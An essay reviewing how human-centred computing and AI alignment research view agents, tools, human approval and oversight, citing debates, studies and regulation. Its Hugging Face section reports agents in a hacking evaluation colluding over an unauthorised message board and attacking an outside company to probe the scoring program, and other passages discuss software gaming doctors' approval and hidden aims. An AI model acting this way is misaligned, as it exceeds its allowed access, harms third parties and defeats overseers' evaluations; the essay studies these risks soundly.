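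Maes described an agent as software that knows its user's habits, takes the initiative, adapts as the user's interests change and keeps running while the user does something else. She thought people would need such help because the web was too large and disorderly to display on a screen, new users were less expert than earlier ones, and everybody had more to keep track of. She expected overloaded people to delegate to software as they already did to assistants. Her laboratory's program Letizia tracked what someone read on the web and searched the linked pages for others of interest. Karnofsky could have called that a tool, since it left the reading and clicking to the user. Maes and Shneiderman disagreed more about who should take the initiative than about whether software should act without approval.

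Maes and Shneiderman also disagreed about whether his autofocus camera was a sort of agent, as Maes suggested. During the debate a colleague took photographs with it, and almost all of them were unusable because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera, and gave the rest to the photographer and perhaps to the manufacturer, whose design had not provided the right feedback. He told the story as a warning about agents, but cameras are among his favourite examples of automation under human control, and the photographer discovered too late what this one had focused on.

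Neither Maes nor Shneiderman won their argument over interface agents and direct manipulation, according to the UIST programme for *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), which schedules them to debate again in Detroit on 4 November. Direct manipulation became the basis of touchscreens, while Maes's interface agents spread under other names, such as recommender systems and AI copilots.

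Maes has since become more critical of how engineers build agents. In 1995 she said that people would ask who was responsible for an agent's actions, but also that they would not be able to live without agents. In a later WIRED article, *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Reece Rogers found her as optimistic as ever about personal automation, but she called engineers "extremely naive" about how people interact with computers. She said that agents were still easy to trick, that users trusted AI answers when they shouldn't, and that this recklessness could cause another collapse of interest in AI.

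Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, tested her concern on real products. "Johnny" is a stock name for a user with no technical training. The researchers reviewed 102 products marketed as AI agents and found three kinds of promise: to operate other software, to create documents and to provide analysis. They then asked 31 people to think aloud while attempting a task of each kind with one of two agents, OpenAI's Operator or Manus.

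Participants were generally impressed and able to complete the tasks, which the researchers had made simple. They also ran into five problems. The agents' abilities did not match what people expected, and the agents acted as though users trusted them before giving users reason to. They also did not adapt to different ways of working together, produced too much text to follow, and were poor at recognising their own limits. The study was small, did not measure harm, and tested products that have since changed. Its most worrying finding for safety is that people could succeed with an agent, and like it, without clearly understanding what it could do.

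### "Just a tool (or a supertool)"

Shneiderman still rejects the word "agent". In March 2026 he gave a conference talk on supertools for searching, which he later described in a posting to his Google Group, *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2026). Before the talk, he wrote to Chirag Shah, who researches information seeking, that people have goals and intentions while any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". He objected that the term "agent" makes computers seem human.

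Shah agreed about what computers are, but thought the phrase might "understate the practical stakes". He replied that a hammer doesn't change what its users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn or make it unclear who is accountable for the result. He thought AI systems do all of this because companies deploy them as if they had agency. He still wished he had used the word "supertool" himself.

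Shah's criticism concerns tools that only answer questions. Shneiderman had reason to take it seriously, because in the same posting he reported a finding that flattering chatbots made people less willing to take responsibility for their behaviour. If a tool can have that effect, calling it a tool does not guarantee that its user will remain responsible and in charge.

Shneiderman proposed adding a control panel to the chat box. ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles, and he thinks most users don't know about them, so his design would let people choose from a display of possible goals, styles, tones and formats. This would help someone who wanted a shorter or more formal answer, but to limit what the system may do on her behalf, she would need controls over spending, files and messages. Ryen White, a researcher who expects agents to transform search, wrote to Shneiderman after the talk that questions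 of control were especially interesting now that AI was taking on long and complex tasks.

Nielsen goes further than Shneiderman and expects people to remain in charge even of superintelligent AI, because evolution gave animals the drive to dominate and AI did not evolve. AI has no desires, he writes, "so it will do what it is told". But a system without desires can still select for an outcome nobody asked for, and OpenAI's agents did so within three weeks.

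### The break-in at Hugging Face

A swarm of OpenAI agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July 2026. The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered its agents' probable role four days later, as it explained in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

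METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

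Human-centred researchers can fairly point out that the harm depended on autonomy. A model that only displayed text could have suggested breaking into Hugging Face, but a person would have had to do it. Shneiderman's principles would also have ruled out a test in which so many machines acted with so little supervision. A person could have approved every connection to an outside company, though not every step taken by 1,200 agents. The example is less useful for comparing products, because a test of hacking has to let the system act, at least in a simulation.

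Alignment researchers can point out that the agents' aims were not the ones their developers intended. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could hack, and many of them targeted the system used to measure this. The prescribing software that learned to win doctors' acceptance failed in a similar way, though it took no actions itself. However, the agents' motives are less certain than their actions, because the reasoning that models write down doesn't always include what influenced them.

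Both lessons can be right. Removing the agents' internet access would have protected Hugging Face but left the agents' aims unchanged. Better aims might have prevented the attack even with internet access, although nobody yet knows how to verify an agent's aims. One incident in a hacking test also cannot show how often agents cause harm in ordinary work.

### Design, demand and law

Developers can decide to build tools. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, the economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reject the idea that AI has an inner logic that leads to full automation. They argue that collaborative AI poses different technical problems, which researchers often ignore. They also argue that a small but growing number of businesses want collaborative AI after disappointing attempts to automate everything.

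A design can also require a person's approval only for the most important actions. In a common scheme that Cognizant describes, the agent does routine work on its own, such as summarising, refers unusual cases to a person, and needs advance permission for anything very hard to undo, such as signing a contract. Nielsen likewise wants agents to pause for approval before irreversible actions. In a hospital, the software could gather a patient's test results without approval but would need a doctor's signature for every dose. The supplier cannot guarantee that this requirement will last, because the hospital's programmers could connect the software's recommendations to a pump.

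Whether hospitals would want to remove the doctor's approval depends on how much time it takes. Gwern's example of the trading firm is persuasive because the human takes up half the total time. A patient with a broken hip spends days in hospital, so a 30-second approval hardly delays her treatment. Removing it would save the doctor about 20 minutes over 40 prescriptions, but the hospital would have to weigh that against the harm from a wrong dose. Commercial pressure to remove people should therefore be weaker in slow, dangerous work than in trading or programming.

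Users also sometimes prefer direct control. Pipeline Mag's *The Prompt Box Lost 94% of the Time to the Ordinary Mouse* (2026) describes an experiment with an editor that offered both a prompt box and click-and-drag controls. People made only 6 per cent of their edits by prompt, mainly to change many things at once or to do something they assumed the controls couldn't. Pipeline Mag labels the article as AI-generated, so it deserves some caution. The percentage may also understate the role of prompts, since one prompt can replace a hundred clicks. Still, the experiment suggests that people don't always want to delegate when they have good controls.

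Demand from users does little for people outside the transaction. Somebody else's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the choice between a tool and an agent. Advocates from both camps doubt that competition will solve this problem. In HCI International's *Successful conclusion of HCII 2026* (2026), Shneiderman reports that Bengio warned in a July speech that pure competition between companies and countries would probably lead to "a race to the bottom". Shneiderman endorsed Bengio's goals but thought current leaders' profit-driven decisions would make them difficult to achieve.

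Gwern accepts that law could slow or even stop the spread of agents, though he thinks there will always be pressure towards them. The EU and Californian rules on the most powerful models mainly require evaluation, reporting and disclosure, so a developer could obey them and still sell an agent. A law meant to keep tools as tools would have to list the actions that need a person's approval. For prescriptions, it could set the limit at level five of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person agrees.

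An inspector could check a log for compliance with an approval law, but the log would show only that the doctor had clicked. Gwern says the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones. He saw signs that the workload was leading them to approve actions without scrutiny, even while the Pentagon insisted that a human would stay in the loop. A hospital could similarly satisfy the law by giving one doctor 400 prescriptions to sign in four hours, or 36 seconds for each. Legislators who wanted her to read them would also have to limit her workload.

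## Interviews and citation studies of the two research communities

Legislators who want the doctor's signature to be a meaningful check on the software would need advice from researchers who know how people behave when they approve its recommendations, and from researchers who know how to find out what it computes. Three recent studies examine how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together and cite each other, and how much they value each other's methods. AI safety includes alignment, but the studies are only indirect evidence about human-centred AI because they look at AI ethics instead.

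AI ethics researchers study discrimination, injustice and accountability, often on behalf of people who never use the system, such as tenants whose landlord uses software to set the rent. Human-centred designers focus more on the person using it. The two groups overlap. *HCC Is All You Need* (Gilbert, 2024) counts FAccT, a leading AI ethics conference, as part of human-centred computing, along with CHI. Both studies of published papers include FAccT, but neither takes its ethics papers from CHI, where a paper on sliders and previews is more likely to appear.

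### Who writes with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. They also found that 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were linked by a chain of no more than five co-authorships, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. The two fields are less connected than they would be by chance, but they are not completely separate.

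The 83.1 per cent is probably less stark than it sounds, because the calculation seems to leave out the authors who had worked on both subjects, who made up just over half of the total. Roytburg and Miller give separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers, which combine to exactly 83.1 per cent if one excludes everybody who works on both.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields. The figure was still 52.9 per cent with the field labels shuffled, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network, in which a few researchers have many co-authors, and has little to do with the division between safety and ethics. Co-authorship is also a poor guide to what researchers read, since an alignment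 researcher could know human-computer interaction research well without writing a paper with anyone in that field.

### Who refers to whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, come closer to measuring reading. They gathered 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers published up to July 2025. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored almost all of them from 1 to 4 on how seriously they engaged with the other field, and from 1 to 4 on how far they combined the ideas of both. The scores put each paper into one of four groups:

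| Group | How the authors treat the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignore it or mention it in passing | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Combine concerns from both without discussing the disagreement | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Discuss the disagreement and work on shared problems | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | Reject the other field's framing | 1.5% | 0.3% |

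Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field at all.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score can't establish that anyone refused. Somebody who proves a theorem about neural networks may have no reason to mention discrimination in hiring. The scores are also rough. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. This increase calls for some caution, because experiments on users have found that people who read an AI's argument tend to agree with it more, whether or not it is right.

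Moral reasoning comes up in 31 per cent of the bridging papers but 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness to attack, a topic in 20 per cent of the disengaged papers. Methods for making AI transparent or interpretable appear in 3 to 10 per cent of the papers in each of the three smaller groups and 19 per cent of the disengaged ones, though the numbers are too small for much confidence in that difference. Researchers from the two fields thus seem to meet mainly over whose values a system should serve, and much less over how to check which values it serves.

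The two communities do share a complaint about evidence. One ethics paper in the collection criticises benchmarks for measuring what a model does but not how it affects people's perceptions and behaviour. A safety paper finds that a probe meant to detect truthfulness may be responding to something simpler, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the largest opportunity for cooperation is a joint account of what evaluations can establish. Such an account would be useful for assessing the prescribing software, which could pass an accuracy test and a user survey and still be dangerous to frail patients.

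### What researchers think of studying people

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, most of them recruited through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They asked about research with human participants, including interviews, experiments and fieldwork. Among the survey respondents, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 sociotechnical work (on AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 governance and 10 philosophy or similar subjects.

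People in every group wanted to do more of this research than they did. They also rated how useful various methods would be for studying four risks, including the erosion of skills and human extinction. For a serious present-day risk, sociotechnical researchers rated studies of people 0.74 points above methods such as automated benchmarks. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers and 0.33 points weaker for future risks. By these estimates, technical researchers still preferred studies of people by about 0.4 points for a serious current risk, but by only about 0.1 for a serious future one, such as extinction.

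Their hesitation is understandable, because nobody can recruit volunteers to use a system that doesn't exist yet. But some questions about future systems depend on human abilities that researchers can test now, such as a doctor's ability to notice a convincing error.

Practical obstacles mattered more than doubts about the methods. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated the effect of too little time at 2.6 and too little money at 2.3, compared with 1.2 for concerns about whether such research is useful or robust. One interviewee thought a computational paper cost less than $1,000, while another had to give up a study budgeted at $300,000 after losing a grant. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. One technical researcher said that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output", and admitted that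 their own work had assumed someone else had done it.

Bo and colleagues compare the situation to explainable AI, where researchers built their methods first and learned only later from experiments that explanations could make decisions worse. They fear that safety researchers will repeat the mistake on a larger scale. They also warn against "human-washing", or adding participants to a study for appearances.

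People who attend a conference on both safety and ethics are probably more open to other fields than most, and those who volunteered for interviews are probably more open still, so Bo and colleagues reasonably suspect that the real divide is wider. Their survey also covered only one side of the divide, and did not set out to measure whether researchers who study people see any value in examining a model's activations.

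### Alignment as a branch of human-centred computing

Some researchers have tried to join the fields by redefining alignment. In a short piece, Gilbert dismisses the circles in which the term became popular as "AGI and crypto researchers/enthusiasts/grifters" and takes alignment to mean what he sees as a more sensible aim, making a complex technology do what people want. Human-centred computing, which includes human-computer interaction, has worked on this for over 40 years. Its researchers have asked whose wishes count, how to discover them, whether they are stable and whether the people concerned can help with the design. Gilbert would like alignment researchers to use this work instead of reinventing it under new names.

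He also states his argument as an equation, with a joke about observing the norms of the field:

{(AI, L) : L ∈ 𝓛, AI ∈ arg min ∫ L(AI′, h) dh} ⊂ HCC

Here h is something people want, and the loss L measures how badly an AI system serves it. The integral adds up the loss over everything people want. An aligned system is one with the lowest total, and Gilbert places all such systems and measures within human-centred computing (HCC).

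Gilbert does not discuss systems that only appear to serve their users, and whether his equation covers them depends on L. If L measured how well the prescribing software really served patients, the version that learned to win doctors' acceptance would score badly, and nobody could call it aligned. But developers have to calculate a loss from something they can observe. If they used doctors' satisfaction, the same version might have the lowest total.

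Gilbert's argument is strongest on deciding what counts as a bad output, which the technical interviewee had left to others. Interviews with doctors and patients are a good way to find that out, but a poor way to find out whether a model has a hidden aim. For that, researchers have needed to audit the model and its training data. Gilbert could classify those audits as human-centred computing too, but they would still require the same skills.

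### Alignment between one user and one system

Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, start from a change in how people use computers. In older software a person chooses each operation, such as deleting a word. With a chatbot she describes the result she wants and leaves the steps to the system. Terry and colleagues, who mostly work at Google and Google DeepMind, divide alignment with such a user into three parts:

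- **Specification alignment:** the user and the system agree on what it should produce.
- **Process alignment:** the user can see and influence how the system produces it.
- **Evaluation alignment:** the system helps the user verify and understand the result.

The prescribing software could support specification alignment by restating the doctor's request as "pain relief for a frail woman of 81" before answering. It could support process alignment by letting the doctor choose which guidelines it consults, and evaluation alignment by showing the blood test that would reveal a wrong dose.

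Process alignment is difficult when nobody can follow the model's computation. Terry and colleagues suggest a "surrogate process", a simpler version that the user can read and change. In a system built by Liu and colleagues, a language model writes code to process data, and ordinary software translates the code into plain-language steps. The user edits the steps and the model writes new code from them. This works because the steps come directly from the code that processes the data. A model may recommend a dose without writing any such code. If the software then listed steps that would lead to the same dose, the doctor could correct the list without learning how the model had chosen the dose.

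This scheme largely leaves out systems with hidden aims. Terry and colleagues write that they limit their coverage of deceptive AI and of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its goal in a way nobody intended. They accept that perhaps no design can fully achieve any of the three kinds of alignment for very advanced systems. Checking can be hard even without deception. Twelve referees spent four years on a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture and concluded that they could not certify it.

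Their most promising idea is to give users the help that alignment researchers have designed for people who judge a model's answers during training. In one proposal, someone assessing a whole novel would instead assess summaries of what happens to each character. A doctor could similarly check a complicated treatment plan one drug at a time. She would do better to get the summaries from a separate system, because software that had learned to win her approval could learn to write reassuring summaries.

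### Alignment in both directions

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that most alignment research treats alignment as fixed and one-way. They reviewed 411 papers, selected from 34,213 in human-computer interaction, language processing, machine learning and related fields, and propose two linked tasks. Aligning AI to humans means building people's values into how developers train and adapt a system. Aligning humans to AI means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to it. Terry and his co-author Meredith Ringel Morris also worked on this review, so two of the three attempts to join the fields have authors in common.

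Shen and colleagues have good reason to include criticism in "aligning humans to AI", a phrase that sounds like teaching people to obey. They cite a finding that explanations AI developers had thought effective did not help people trying to detect a system's errors. Another study found that AI assistance changed how people wrote and what they thought of writing, which created new requirements for the next generation of assistants.

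Of these three attempts, theirs comes closest to recognising a system that only appears to serve its user. They discuss "inner alignment", the problem of getting a system to adopt the goal its developers specified, and warn that AI may make "correct" decisions for "incorrect" reasons that are difficult to discern. Their framework therefore allows for a hidden aim. But their review analyses models' outputs and leaves out the intermediate representations, where interpretability researchers look for such reasons, so it collects little of the evidence needed to find one.

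Without that evidence, adapting to AI could make matters worse, because doctors who had learned to trust software that favours whatever they accept would miss more of its errors.

### Shneiderman, Russell and superintelligence

Shneiderman has debated agents with Maes and discussed supertools with Shah, but no sustained exchange about supertools between him and an alignment researcher has been found. One may exist, since he has written a book on human-centred AI and at least 155 notes to his online group. His web page for the book, which also presents his main papers and several talks, names no alignment researcher. The closest to an exchange is his response to Bengio's speech in July 2026. In the other direction, Terry and colleagues cite Shneiderman, but for his older account of direct manipulation, which they use as a model of how to describe a new way of using computers.

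Shneiderman's known remarks on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, are brief. In 2021 he denied that machines acting on their own could, in any meaningful sense, outdo or replace people in intelligence, creativity or responsibility. On his web page he says that both the dreams and the nightmares about AI put machines in charge, and he offers human-centred AI as a third possibility. The Next Web likewise presented the approach as a way to reduce fears of existential threats. An alignment researcher would answer that reducing fear helps only if the danger is small or the approach also reduces the danger.

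Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, takes the opposite view of the danger in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In an article for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he proposes building machines that are uncertain what their true objective is, which he expects to make them easier to control and more likely to defer to people.

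Russell and Shneiderman both want people to stay in control, but Russell calls the agent the central technical concept in AI, while Shneiderman wants designers to stop thinking in terms of agents. Prescription software built on Russell's principle might treat a doctor's click on "accept" as evidence of what she wants, rather than as the goal itself, and ask her a question when that evidence was ambiguous. Shneiderman would give her sliders and a log. She could check for herself whether the sliders worked, but she would have to trust someone else's assurance that the software was uncertain about its objective.
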